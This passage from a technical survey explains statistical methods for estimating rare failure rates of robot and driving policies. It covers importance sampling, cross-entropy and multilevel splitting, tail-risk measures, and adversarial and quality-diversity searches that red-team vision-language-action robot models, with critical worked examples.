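The reweighting described earlier corrected a suite that happened to have the wrong mix of scenes. *Importance sampling* applies the same correction to a mix that the tester has distorted deliberately. The tester writes down the distribution *d(x)* whose failure rate they want, and then draws the test scenes from a *proposal distribution* *q(x)* that produces more failures. Each result again gets the weight w(x) = d(x)/q(x). If *yᵢ* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate is

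F̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) yᵢ.

A scene that the proposal makes 50 times as common counts one fiftieth as much, so the distortion cancels on average, as in the earlier reweighting. If *q(x)* is above zero in every scene that *d* allows and in which the policy can fail, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many tests is *F_d*, the failure rate under *d*.

Unbiased doesn't mean precise. With *p(x)* again standing for the failure probability in scene *x*, the variance of the estimate is

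(1/n) · (∫ d(x)² p(x) / q(x) dx − F_d²).

Since *q(x)* is in the denominator, the variance becomes very large if the policy fails in scenes that are much rarer under the proposal than under *d*. The variance is lowest when *q(x)* is proportional to d(x)√p(x). If every scene either always fails or never fails, this ideal proposal contains only the failing scenes, in the same proportions as under *d*. Every trial then fails and has weight *F_d*, so a single trial gives the exact answer. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that nobody can use this proposal, because writing it down requires the probability that the tester wants to find.

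Even a rough approximation helps a great deal. Suppose a policy always fails in a region that has a probability of 0.1%, and the tester knows where the region is and puts half the trials there. Each failure then has a weight of 0.002. A thousand trials give about 500 failures and a relative error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need about a million trials to reach the same error.

Testers usually protect themselves against a poor proposal by mixing in the original distribution:

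q(x) = (1 − ε) r(x) + ε d(x).

Here *r(x)* is the distribution that favours dangerous scenes, and ε is the share of trials that come from *d*. Every scene possible under *d* can still be drawn, and no weight can exceed 1/ε. If ε is 10%, the variance is at most about ten times that of plain sampling, however badly the tester chooses *r*.

### A walking robot and a banana

He and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate of the Go2 robot. The simulator places a bump or hollow near the robot at each step. Its distance, sideways offset, radius and height each have ten possible values, giving 10,000 combinations that are equally likely under *d*. A small neural network trained on earlier rollouts gives each combination a risk score. If any score is above 0.3, the proposal normally gives more probability to high-scoring combinations and spreads 1% evenly over all of them.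 A rollout's weight is the product of its steps' weights.

The estimated failure rate from 119,990 rollouts was 3.58 per 10,000. It fell to 1.47 per 10,000 after the researchers retrained the robot on risky terrain and added a rule for switching between the old and new controllers.

Plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures in the earlier test. The proposal produced at least 15 times as many, since 681 rollouts failed before the retraining and succeeded afterwards under matched random seeds. Another 335 succeeded before and failed afterwards. Without the weights, the failure rate would appear to have fallen by 0.29 percentage points, about 14 times the weighted drop of 0.021 points. Failure counts from a test like this will give a badly wrong failure rate if they are used without the weights.

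Finding 15 times as many failures doesn't make the estimate as precise as running 15 times as many plain rollouts would, because the weights can be very unequal. With a uniform share ε of 1%, the weight of a single step can be as high as 100, and the weights of three such steps multiply to a million. The per-step limit of 1/ε therefore does little to limit a long rollout's total weight when the proposal acts at every step.

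The results also depend on the pass/fail verdicts and on the distribution *d*. A Go2 rollout counts as a failure if the robot falls, hits something hard, gets stuck or runs out of time. If a checker wrongly rejected 0.1% of successful walks, the measured failure rate would be at least 0.1%, which is nearly three times the true rate. The distribution *d* is uniform over simulated bumps, and nobody has matched it to real ground.

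He and colleagues also tried the method on a physical robot arm that used π0.5 to put a banana on a plate. From 50 trials, they estimated a failure rate of 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. With 50 plain trials at that rate, the interval would extend about 9 percentage points in either direction instead of about 5. For the retrained system, they estimated a failure rate of 3.7%, with an interval from 1.3% to 6.6%.

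The second interval is less trustworthy than it looks. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²,

which was 12.44 for these 50 trials. It follows that at least one scene carried 8% or more of the total weight. If the weights averaged about 1, as they should, the retrained system must have succeeded in that scene, since all its failures together add up to only 3.7%. A single failure there would have raised the estimate to about 12%. The researchers computed the interval by resampling the 50 recorded trials, so it can't include a failure that none of those trials contained.

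Another problem is that He et al. used the same risk model to choose the training scenes, switch between the two controllers and choose the test scenes. If the model wrongly rates some banana positions as safe, the robot gets little extra training on them, the old controller stays in use there, and few test scenes cover them either. For the banana task, He et al. fitted the model to 99 episodes and held none out to check it.

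### A precise estimate of half the failures

An invented example shows the most common way importance sampling goes wrong. A policy always fails in two separate regions, each with probability 0.1%, so its true failure rate is 0.2%. The tester knows about only one of the regions and runs 1,000 trials, using a proposal that puts 90% of them in the known region and draws the other 10% from *d*.

About 900 trials fall in the known region, and after weighting they add almost exactly 0.1% to the estimate. The unknown region gets only 0.1 trials on average, so 90% of the time it gets none. In that case, the tester reports a failure rate of 0.1%, half the true rate, with a standard error of about 0.001 percentage points.

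In nearly all the other cases, exactly one trial lands in the unknown region. That trial has a weight of 10 and adds one percentage point, which raises the estimate to 1.1%, more than five times the true rate. The estimates average 0.2% over many repetitions, so the method is unbiased, but no single test gives an estimate near 0.2%. The true standard error is 0.32 points, more than twice the 0.14 points of a plain test of the same size.

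The tester can't see this in the usual diagnostics. The weights average about 1, as they should, and the estimate hardly changes if the tester repeats the whole test. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen even in one dimension. In its theorem, a system fails when a normally distributed quantity is either very high or very low, and the proposal is centred on the high failures. If the system fails above 4 or below −3, for example, the true failure probability is about 1 in 720. A proposal centred at 4 almost never produces a value below −3, so the estimate settles near 1 in 32,000 and its measured error looks small.

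Reporting the two groups of trials separately makes the weakness visible. In the example, about 100 of the 1,000 trials were plain draws from *d*. If none of them failed outside the known region, the zero-failure bound still allows a failure rate of up to 3% there, 30 times the reported total. Drawing half the trials from *d* lowers that bound to 0.6% and raises the chance that at least one trial lands in the unknown region from 10% to 39%, while the relative error for the known region rises only from about 1% to 3%. The larger share of plain draws is therefore better for a robot policy whose failure regions are mostly unknown.

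Arief and colleagues instead train a classifier that marks a deliberately oversized set of scenes as failures, so that the set includes every true failure. The probability of this set is then an upper bound on the failure rate. The guarantee assumes that any scene more extreme than a failing one also fails. That may be reasonable for an object's mass, since a gripper that drops a 1 kg object will probably drop a 2 kg one. It is much less plausible for the position of a camera or a bowl, where a policy can fail at one place and succeed on both sides of it.

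### Learning a proposal from the results

Unlike the approaches above, the *cross-entropy method* doesn't require the tester to know a failure region in advance. It learns a proposal distribution over several rounds of tests. It needs a graded safety score rather than just a pass or fail result, because the early rounds may contain no failures.

O'Kelly and colleagues applied it to complete driving systems on a simulated stretch of the I-80 highway in California. Each simulation included the car under test and five others, with random starting positions and speeds and with driving styles modelled on recorded traffic. The score was the shortest *time to collision* during the drive, roughly the time until two vehicles would crash if they kept going as they were.

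In each round, the computer draws scenes from the current proposal, runs them and selects the most dangerous 1%. It then adjusts the proposal to make similar scenes more common, weighting each selected scene by d(x)/q(x) so that improbable scenes don't dominate. The cutoff score for the most dangerous 1% falls from round to round until it reaches the level the tester considers dangerous. The tester then freezes the proposal and draws fresh scenes from it for an ordinary importance-sampling estimate.

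The learned proposal placed other cars so that they boxed in the test car, and made the cars behind it 20% faster. It produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling for a policy that drives from camera images. These are the estimates for that policy, in events per 100,000 simulations with their standard errors:

| Time to collision below | Cross-entropy method, 50,000 simulations | Plain sampling, 50,000 simulations |
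|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

O'Kelly and colleagues emphasize the method's smaller standard errors, which appear in the first three rows. But its estimates are also lower in every row, by about 2.5 standard errors at 0.24. The four rows are not independent, since an event below 0.22 also counts as one below 0.25. For a policy that drives by lidar, the researchers also had a reference estimate from 1.3 million plain simulations. The cross-entropy estimate was lower at three of four thresholds, once by about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, but it would also happen if the learned proposal undersampled some of the dangerous scenes.

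The proposal's form makes such neglect likely. O'Kelly and colleagues gave each factor a single-peaked distribution, independent of the other factors. Such a proposal can't concentrate on two separate failure regions without also sampling the scenes between them. Arief and colleagues identify too simple a family of distributions as one way the cross-entropy method can produce an underestimate that nobody notices.

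A claimed saving of "10 times" should count the simulations used for learning. For the lidar policy, the method ran 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations before the final 100,000. Its estimate at the lowest threshold was 19.8 events per million, with a standard error of 8.9. Plain sampling with all 600,000 simulations would have had a standard error of about 5. The researchers used this policy to tune the method and probably ran more rounds than it needed. For the camera policy, they used only 20 rounds of 1,000.

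### Reaching rare failures in stages

*Multilevel splitting*, also called *subset simulation*, needs no formula for the proposal. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the idea dates from 1951 and copes better with many factors than the cross-entropy method does. If low values of a safety score *f(x)* are dangerous, the tester sets a series of falling levels L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K, the last of which counts as failure. The failure probability is then a product of larger probabilities:

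P(f < L_K) = P(f < L₁) · P(f < L₂ | f < L₁) · … · P(f < L_K | f < L_K₋₁).

Suppose the failure probability is 1 in 10,000, the product of four factors of 10% each. The tester runs 1,000 random scenes and keeps the 100 with the lowest scores. The tester then copies these scenes and changes each copy slightly, rejecting any change that raises the score above the cutoff for those 100. An acceptance rule also ensures that scenes common under the distribution *d* remain common among the copies. The tester keeps the 100 lowest-scoring scenes from the new set and repeats the process.

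If the copies are as good as independent draws, about 4,000 rollouts give a relative error of 19%. Plain sampling needs about 280,000 to reach the same error. In practice, copies of the same scene resemble each other, so the error is larger unless the computer makes many changes, each of which requires another rollout.

Driving research soon adopted this approach. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) sets the levels during the test by discarding a fixed share of the scenes at each stage, so the tester doesn't have to guess them. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) replaces the sharp levels with a chain of distributions that shift gradually towards the failures. It also uses the gradient of the safety score to find which changes make a scene more dangerous.

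For robot policies, the main obstacle to splitting is finding a suitable score. A record of success or failure has no intermediate levels, and a graded score helps only if scenes close to failure score worse than safe ones. That is plausible for an arm that nearly knocks over a glass, since the tester can measure the clearance. It may not hold when a policy reaches for the wrong object, because the movement can look normal even in scenes very similar to those where the policy fails. Splitting would then discard these similar scenes at the first level.

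This procedure can also miss one of two failure regions. If all 100 surviving scenes lie around one region, small changes to their copies won't produce scenes in the other. The final product then estimates the probability of the first region only, and the results give no sign that the second was missed. Running the whole procedure several times from fresh random scenes helps if the survivors sometimes end up around the other region.

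### How bad are the failures?

A dropped towel and a broken window count equally in a failure rate. If a tester assigns each rollout a cost *C*, the simplest summary is the mean cost. Importance sampling can estimate this mean by replacing *yᵢ* with the cost of rollout *i*. The proposal distribution should then favour costly failures as well as probable ones.

The mean can still hide rare disasters, so risk analysts also measure the tail of the cost distribution. For a tail level α, such as 10%, the *value at risk* VaR_α is the smallest cost that at least a share 1 − α of the rollouts does not exceed. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share α of rollouts:

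CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u du.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example in which 90 of 100 rollouts have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each. With a budget of 25 per rollout, the mean of 10 is within budget, but the CVaR at 10% is 100, four times the budget. The value at risk is 0, because 90% of the rollouts have zero cost. It marks where the tail begins and doesn't depend on how large the costs in the tail are.

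If the only costs are 0 for success and 1 for failure, the CVaR is F/α, or 1 if *F* is larger than α. A policy that fails 2% of the time has a CVaR of 0.2 at the 10% level, which is just its failure rate multiplied by 10. A severity scale is therefore necessary for the CVaR to add information beyond the failure rate, but it isn't sufficient. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove that the CVaR is still only a rescaled mean whenever less-than-perfect outcomes are rarer than the tail level. At the 10% level, the worst 10% of rollouts then include every failure, and the rest of that 10% are successes.

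Here are two invented policies that both fail in 2% of rollouts and have the same mean cost:

| | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure costs 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 19 in 20 failures cost 1, the rest cost 181 | 0.2 | 2 | 19 | 181 |

Only a tail level below the failure rate distinguishes the two. A better policy fails less often, so the level has to be smaller, which leaves fewer rollouts in the tail. Out of 1,000 plain rollouts, only one belongs to the worst 0.1%, so estimating the cost of that tail is again a rare-event problem. The costs assigned to failures are a judgement about what matters, and testers should publish them so that others can substitute their own.

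Bourigault and colleagues tried to estimate CVaR with fewer simulated steps when a tester can restart the simulator from any state. Most steps in a complete rollout occur in ordinary states, where extra data hardly changes the estimate of the tail. Their method runs a small pilot to calculate how strongly uncertainty about each state and action affects the CVaR. It then uses most of the remaining steps where that effect is largest.

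On CliffWalking, a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, the mean squared error was 76% lower than with complete rollouts for the same number of steps. But in tests on question-answering by language models, the basic method did worse than an even split for two of six models, because the pilot had missed rare but important outcomes. Mixing in states in proportion to how often the policy visits them fixed this. Importance sampling has the same weakness and much the same remedy. The theory assumes finite sets of states and actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot arm that works from camera images.

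Tetteh and Fleming used CVaR to examine policies trained to keep their average cost within a budget. In the navigation tasks, a simulated robot incurs a cost for each time step in which it breaks a safety rule, and the budget is 25 per episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs to get a tail cost. On one task, policies trained with a standard algorithm called CPO had a mean cost of 19 but a tail cost of 139. On another, in which the robot must push an object, policies trained with the researchers' own method had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204.

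These are real cases of policies that are safe on average and unsafe in the tail, but both also did their tasks poorly. CPO earned a return of 2.9 where the best algorithms earned more than 25, and the pushing policies earned almost nothing. Most of the other navigation policies exceeded the budget on average too, so a tester would have rejected them without looking at the tail. In simulated running and walking, by contrast, the researchers' method kept even the tail within budget in every training run on three of four tasks. Each tail figure is based on ten episodes, and a 10% level gives little information about failures that happen once in 1,000 episodes.

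### The worst rollouts and the worst scenes

CVaR as defined so far averages over the worst rollouts regardless of scene, but the owner of one kitchen cares more about the worst scenes. A tester can apply the same formula to the failure probability *p(x)* and average it over the worst 10% of scenes. The result is 2% for policy A from the earlier example, which fails 2% of the time in every scene, and 20% for policy B, which always fails in 2% of scenes and never in the others. This measure distinguishes the two policies without a severity scale because *p(x)* can take any value between 0 and 1, even if each rollout only succeeds or fails.

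Nobody observes *p(x)* directly, and choosing scenes with many observed failures also selects for bad luck. Suppose a tester runs both policies five times in each of 500 scenes and picks the 50 scenes with the most failures. Policy A fails about 50 times in 2,500 rollouts, and those failures fall in about 48 different scenes. The 50 worst scenes therefore contain practically all of them, so the measured failure rate is 50 out of 250, or 20%, which is ten times the true rate. The tester measures the same 20% for policy B, whose 50 failures all come from ten scenes. With only five rollouts per scene, luck accounts for nearly all of policy A's result.

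The remedy is to rerun the 50 chosen scenes and count only the new rollouts. With five more rollouts per scene, policy A fails about 5 times in 250 and policy B about 50 times. The new failure rate is a fair estimate for the chosen scenes, but it can be lower than the true average over the worst 10%, because some of the worst scenes may have gone well the first time and so were not selected.

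## How do adversarial searches find failure regions, and which do they overlook?

To repair a policy, a developer needs examples of scenes where it fails, even if nobody knows how common those scenes are. *Adversarial search* chooses test scenes to make the policy fail. The surrogate models described earlier also use past results to pick the next trial, but they are built to predict the score everywhere. An adversarial search looks for low scores and may leave most of scene space untested.

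### Searching for the worst scene

A simulator returns the result of a rollout but not how that result would change if the lamp moved slightly to the left. Testers therefore use *black-box* methods, which need only a score for each scene. A common one is the *covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy* (CMA-ES), for which Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives a full derivation. In each round, the computer draws a batch of scenes from a normal distribution,

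x = m + σ · N(0, C),

where *m* is the scene at the centre, σ is the step size and *C* is the covariance matrix, which sets the shape and direction of the cloud of scenes. It runs the policy in every scene and ranks the scenes from worst result to best. The new centre is a weighted average of the worst ones, with the most weight on the very worst.

With a batch of eight, a simple choice is to average the four worst scenes with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the bowl was 4, 3, 5 and 2 cm to the right of its usual place in those scenes, the next round is centred 3.7 cm to the right.

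The computer also updates *C*, which stretches the cloud in the directions that led to worse results. If a gripper drops objects that are both heavy and slippery, the cloud can stretch diagonally across mass and friction. The cross-entropy search of O'Kelly and colleagues couldn't do this because it gave each factor an independent distribution.

Like that search, CMA-ES samples from a distribution with only one peak, so it tends to settle in a single failure region, which may not be the worst. Hansen does not aim to find the best possible solution, since doing so is often neither feasible nor relevant in practice.

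### Keeping the worst scene of each kind

*Quality-diversity search* tries to avoid returning many versions of the same failure. It sorts scenes into grid cells by how the policy responds to them, and keeps the scene with the highest failure rate found in each cell. It aims to maximize the sum of these rates, so a near copy of a known failure adds almost nothing.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to VLA models. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The paper's method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers in the scenes of LIBERO-Spatial. Six set the camera's position and angle, three set the lamp's position, three set the table's colour, and three set the colour of reflected highlights. The other ten set the objects' positions.

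A search that moves objects freely can make the instruction meaningless. If the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search has moved the two apart, no bowl fits the description. An optimization program then finds the smallest change that makes the description fit again, and the search receives a penalty that grows with the size of that change.

The policy runs four times in each scene. Zhao and colleagues describe its response by recording the activations of the last layer before the action output at the start of each rollout, which they call the model's "first impression" of the scene. This gives 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. They reduce these to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data varies most. The two numbers place the scene in one of 10,000 cells.

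CMA-ES proposes eight scenes per round, but its score is no longer just the failure rate. Each cell has a threshold *t*, which starts at zero. A scene with measured failure rate P̂ scores P̂ − t, and then the threshold rises:

t ← 0.9t + 0.1 · max(P̂, t).

After ten scenes with a 75% failure rate land in the same cell, that cell's threshold is 0.49. An eleventh such scene scores only 0.26, whereas a scene with a 50% failure rate in an empty cell scores 0.5. The search therefore leaves a region before exhausting it. If no scene in a round scores above zero, the search restarts from the worst scene in one of the occupied cells.

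### Three models and 3,200 rollouts

Zhao and colleagues gave each search 3,200 rollouts per model, four for each of 800 scenes. They tested three VLA models: π0-FAST (a variant of π0), OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. They compared Q-DEG with plain CMA-ES, which uses only the failure rate, and with randomization, which draws scenes from a fixed normal distribution around the usual LIBERO scene. They counted a scene as a find if the policy failed in one, two or three of its four rollouts.

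All the methods found hundreds of such scenes. Plain CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG overall, but Q-DEG found more for π0.5, the most robust model. Randomization caused few failures in OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The paper plots these counts but doesn't give exact figures. However, the success rates it reports for π0.5 on the scenes found by randomization are all multiples of 1/168, which would fit 42 test scenes with four rollouts each. The test scenes were a fifth of those found, so randomization would have found about 210 in total.

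The researchers measured diversity by using DINOv2 to calculate the average distance between the first camera images of all the scenes the searches found. Q-DEG's scenes were the most diverse for every model, while plain CMA-ES's scenes clustered around a few configurations.

They also tried drawing every parameter evenly from its whole permitted range, and here they do print the numbers:

| | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
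|---|---|---|---|
| Finds in 3,200 rollouts | 0 | 29 | 179 |
| Average image distance | 0 | 0.255 | 0.291 |

π0-FAST did not get a zero for being robust. The policies failed so consistently in these scenes that few had even one success, and a scene with four failures doesn't count as a find. A perfect policy would also have scored zero.

### A found failure is not a failure rate

Zhao and colleagues set aside a fifth of the scenes each method found and reran the original models on them. π0.5 succeeds in 98.4% of rollouts on the default suite, but it succeeded in only 77.4% on the scenes from randomization, 55.0% on those from plain CMA-ES and 38.0% on those from Q-DEG.

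These sets contain only scenes in which the policy had already failed at least once, so the last number does not show that π0.5 fails 62% of the time when the scene changes. If a search finds 300 scenes inside a policy's only failure region, the success rate on those scenes is the same whether the region covers one in ten or one in a million of the scenes the robot will meet.

Importance weights could in principle turn the failures a search finds into an estimated failure rate, but calculating them requires the probability that the search would propose each scene. This probability is hard to work out for Q-DEG because its proposal distribution changes every round and the repair step moves many different proposals to the edge of the permitted area.

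Randomization comes closest to measuring a failure rate because it draws its scenes from a fixed distribution. The share of failures in all 3,200 rollouts would estimate the rate under that distribution, apart from the effect of repairs. But the comparison leaves out scenes that always succeeded or always failed.

The search also selected some scenes because of chance failures. Every selected scene had at least one failure in four rollouts, so the average success rate over any set of them was at most 75% at selection. On fresh rollouts, π0.5 succeeded 77.4% of the time on the scenes that randomization found.

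A low success rate on a searched set of scenes doesn't show that the search was good. π0-FAST succeeded in only 27.9% of rollouts on scenes from plain CMA-ES, compared with 54.8% on scenes from Q-DEG, which trades some severity for variety.

### Scenes that always fail

Q-DEG sets a scene's failure rate to zero if all four rollouts fail. This rule is meant to favor scenes in which the policy can sometimes succeed, because the policy is later retrained on its own successes. It also removes scenes that no robot could complete.

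If the true failure probability in a scene is *p*, the average measured rate would normally be *p*. The rule takes away the cases with four failures, which have probability p⁴, so the average becomes

p − p⁴.

| True failure probability | Average measured rate under the rule |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.44 |
| 63% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0 |

The search therefore prioritizes scenes where the policy fails about 63% of the time, and gives about the same priority to a scene with a 90% failure probability as to one with 25%. It finds the edges of failure regions but avoids their interiors. If a region has a sharp edge, with almost no scenes between sure success and sure failure, the search may miss it entirely.

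The two policies from the first section show how badly this can mislead. Policy A fails 2% of the time in every scene, so the chance of one to three failures in four rollouts is 7.8%, and a search through 800 scenes would flag about 62 of them. The same search would flag no scenes for policy B, which does have a failure region, because B fails on every rollout inside that region and on none outside it.

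A tester who wants to map failures rather than collect training data can easily fix this by listing the scenes with four failures separately, since the rollouts are already done. A planner with full knowledge of the scene, such as the one Guru and colleagues used, could then identify which of these scenes are impossible.

Q-DEG's measure of variety can also miss differences between scenes. The two numbers that place a scene in the grid capture only about half of the variance in the activations. Two scenes that differ in the other half can land in the same cell, where the objective counts only the worse one. Principal component analysis also keeps the directions with the most variation, whether or not they are related to failure. For example, a change in table colour might alter the activations a lot, while a small shift of the lamp that makes the arm miss might hardly alter them.

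The activations also come from the start of the rollout, so they may not distinguish a scene where the arm reaches for the wrong bowl from one where it drops the right bowl ten seconds later. Q-DEG's advantage is in image distances, which measure how different the scenes look rather than how many causes of failure they contain.

### Changing shapes, images and hazards

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for object shapes that a robot can't handle, whereas none of Q-DEG's 25 numbers changes an object's shape. Their program pulls a few points on an object's surface, holds others fixed and bends the rest smoothly between them. A vision-language model or a person chooses the points, and a search similar to CMA-ES sets how far to pull them.

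For a grasping system tested on 22 household objects, the worst shapes the search found reduced the success rate by 76.3% on average, compared with the original objects. Pulling the same points at random already reduced it by 65.1%, so the search added about 11 percentage points. With limits on how far the points could move, the drop was still 58.3%.

They then 3D-printed two altered versions of a USB plug. In 40 real trials per shape, an insertion policy succeeded 90% of the time with the original plug, and 22.5% and 55% of the time with the altered ones. These are real failures, but the result doesn't show how many plugs in a factory have such shapes.

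Rollouts are slow, so some researchers try to predict failures without running the policy. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024; earlier titled *From Mystery to Mastery*) uses reinforcement learning to train a program that changes the scene step by step, for example by making the table black and then halving the light. The program earns a reward when the policy fails. To cover untested changes, a neural network first learns from recorded rollouts to place scenes with similar outcomes close together. The program then moves through this space, and at each step it uses the result of the nearest recorded rollout.

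Sagar and colleagues report that their method found up to 23% more distinct vulnerabilities than vision-language models did. Their main benchmark tests whether a method ranks a failed case above a successful one. Theirs did so for 80.7% of pairs on average, compared with 54.3% for GPT-4o given five examples and 50% for guessing. On simulated changes it had never seen, the method's accuracy was 61% to 80%. But it will probably miss a failure region far from every recorded failure, because it assigns steps into that region the result of a recorded success.

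Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, instead used an image generator to edit camera images from normal operation, adding a person or a bin, or changing the lighting or the table. They classed an image as unfamiliar if the policy's internal activations for it differed from those for ordinary images by more than a threshold distance. They chose the threshold so that the share of ordinary images classed as unfamiliar matched the policy's normal failure rate. For each change, the predicted failure rate was the share of edited images classed as unfamiliar.

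Majumdar and colleagues tested the predictions in more than 500 real trials under 12 changed conditions. For one policy, the method correctly predicted that a person near the table would matter much less than a change in the table's height. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%. The average error in the predicted success rates was 0.10 for this policy and 0.19 for another. With about 20 trials per condition, sampling noise would produce an average error of only about 0.1, so it can't fully explain the second policy's error, although the researchers describe these errors as roughly the noise to expect.

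The method can't detect a change that doesn't show in an image, such as a heavier object. Editing the lighting leaves shadows where they were. Because the researchers varied one factor at a time, they could not have found a failure like the one in Liao and colleagues' map, which appeared only with one combination of camera and table height.

A search can look for harm instead of task failure. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) added one hazard, such as a knife, to ordinary LIBERO scenes without changing the instruction. The method recorded the arm's normal path, placed the hazard on or near it, and then moved the hazard up to ten times, usually 1 cm at a time, towards the closest point of the path or the place where the gripper closed. The search stopped as soon as the arm did something unsafe, such as grabbing the knife.

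It succeeded in 64.9% of cases for OpenVLA and 95.5% for π0.5, and the rates for four other models fell in between. More capable policies were generally unsafe more often, perhaps because a policy that reliably completes its movement is also more likely to reach the hazard. Many unsafe rollouts still completed the task, so a normal success checker would have passed them.

The 95.5% comes from a search that could try again after every safe rollout. When Zhang and colleagues reran the scenes tuned for π0.5, a single new rollout was unsafe 59.3% of the time, up from 57.0% before tuning. At least one of five new rollouts was unsafe 87.7% of the time. For this model, most of the effect came from putting the hazard on the arm's path and trying repeatedly, and very little came from the small adjustments made during tuning.

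### Retraining on the failures

Zhao and colleagues retrained each model on the shortest successful rollout from every find, together with a tenth of its original training data. These are the success rates before and after retraining on Q-DEG's finds:

| Model | Default suite | Q-DEG's held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% → 89.6% | 54.8% → 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% → 93.8% | 47.2% → 69.1% |
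| π0.5 | 98.4% → 95.6% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

Failures on the default suite rose considerably after further training, from 8 to 22 in 500 rollouts for π0.5 and from 16 to 52 for π0-FAST, though the researchers call the loss minor. They also write that Q-DEG causes less of this forgetting than the other methods, but OpenVLA-OFT lost 2.4 points after training on Q-DEG's scenes and only 1.4 after training on scenes from randomization.

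Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on the mix of scenes the robot meets. If it meets only these two kinds, retraining helps π0.5 when more than about 6% of the scenes are Q-DEG's kind, and helps π0-FAST when more than about 85% are.

The gains carried over unevenly to scenes found by other searches. On scenes found by plain CMA-ES, π0.5 improved from 55.0% to 58.0% after training with Q-DEG, compared with 69.2% after training on scenes CMA-ES found. Fixing one group of failures may help little with another, even when both come from the same 25 parameters.

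The other methods also had mixed results. Goel and colleagues retrained a simulated insertion policy and raised its success rate on one altered plug from 25.0% to 87.8%. They say that retraining preserves performance on the original plug, but their table shows it falling from 96% to 87.5% in this case. Retraining for the second altered plug caused no such loss.

Sagar and colleagues improved a lifting policy's accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8% using failures their program selected, compared with 85.5% using all known failures and about seven times as much data. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance. Success rates in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold, and performance under normal conditions also improved. They drew 80% of every training batch from the original data, which may be why the policy didn't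 get worse at what it had already learned.

### Implausible scenes, narrow searches and when to stop

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of driving policies, raises several objections to searches guided only by outcomes. The search may exploit loopholes in the simulator or keep producing one narrow family of failures. If a policy is weak enough to fail almost everywhere, the outcomes also no longer guide the search, as happened when Zhao and colleagues drew scenes for π0-FAST from the full range.

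All of the methods above restrict the scenes in some way. Q-DEG repairs object positions, Goel and colleagues can limit how far a surface moves, and Majumdar and colleagues use a vision-language model to reject bad edits. These restrictions keep scenes possible, but not necessarily likely. For example, a scene with a green lamp and a camera tilted to one side passes Q-DEG's repair because the instruction still makes sense, but few owners will have a kitchen like that. Tighter restrictions also exclude some realistic failures along with the absurd ones.

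A search for failures also finds mistakes in the success checker. If a checker wrongly rejects finished tasks in 1% of scenes, the errors barely change the result of a random test, but the failures a search reports can all come from those scenes. Q-DEG's rule about four failures gives some protection, since a checker that rejects every success in a scene makes all four rollouts look like failures. For other methods, a person has to watch recordings of the reported failures.

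Quality-diversity search is the main response to the objection about narrowness. It produced more varied scenes than plain CMA-ES, but it varies them only along the dimensions the tester specifies. Do and colleagues add that two scenes with the same bad outcome can have different causes, such as seeing an obstacle too late or seeing it and steering badly. They propose analysing what the policy was attending to and how uncertain it was, then using that diagnosis to design the next scenes.

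There is no good rule yet for when to stop a search. Zhang and colleagues stop at the first unsafe rollout or after ten adjustments, and Zhao and colleagues stop when the budget runs out. Neither rule depends on how many failure regions remain. The Good-Turing estimate from the section on random tests doesn't help, because it requires independent draws and each round of a search depends on the last.

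A rough alternative comes from ecology, where biologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If one search finds 12 failure regions, a second search from a different starting point finds 10, and 6 regions appear in both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every region is equally easy to find. Two runs of the same method tend to miss the same regions, so the true number is probably higher. For example, two runs of Q-DEG could find exactly the same regions and both miss every scene in which the policy never succeeds.

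## Can simulators and video world models reveal real failures?

Most of the large tests and searches described so far ran in simulation, because tens of thousands of real trials would take weeks or months. In simulation, many rollouts can run at once, nobody has to reset the scene, and nothing gets damaged.

But a simulated failure matters only if the real robot fails in the same scene. The altered USB plugs that Goel and colleagues found in simulation also made a real arm fail. A few confirmed examples don't show how many other simulated failures are real, though, or how many real failures never occur in the simulator.

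### Physics simulators and video world models

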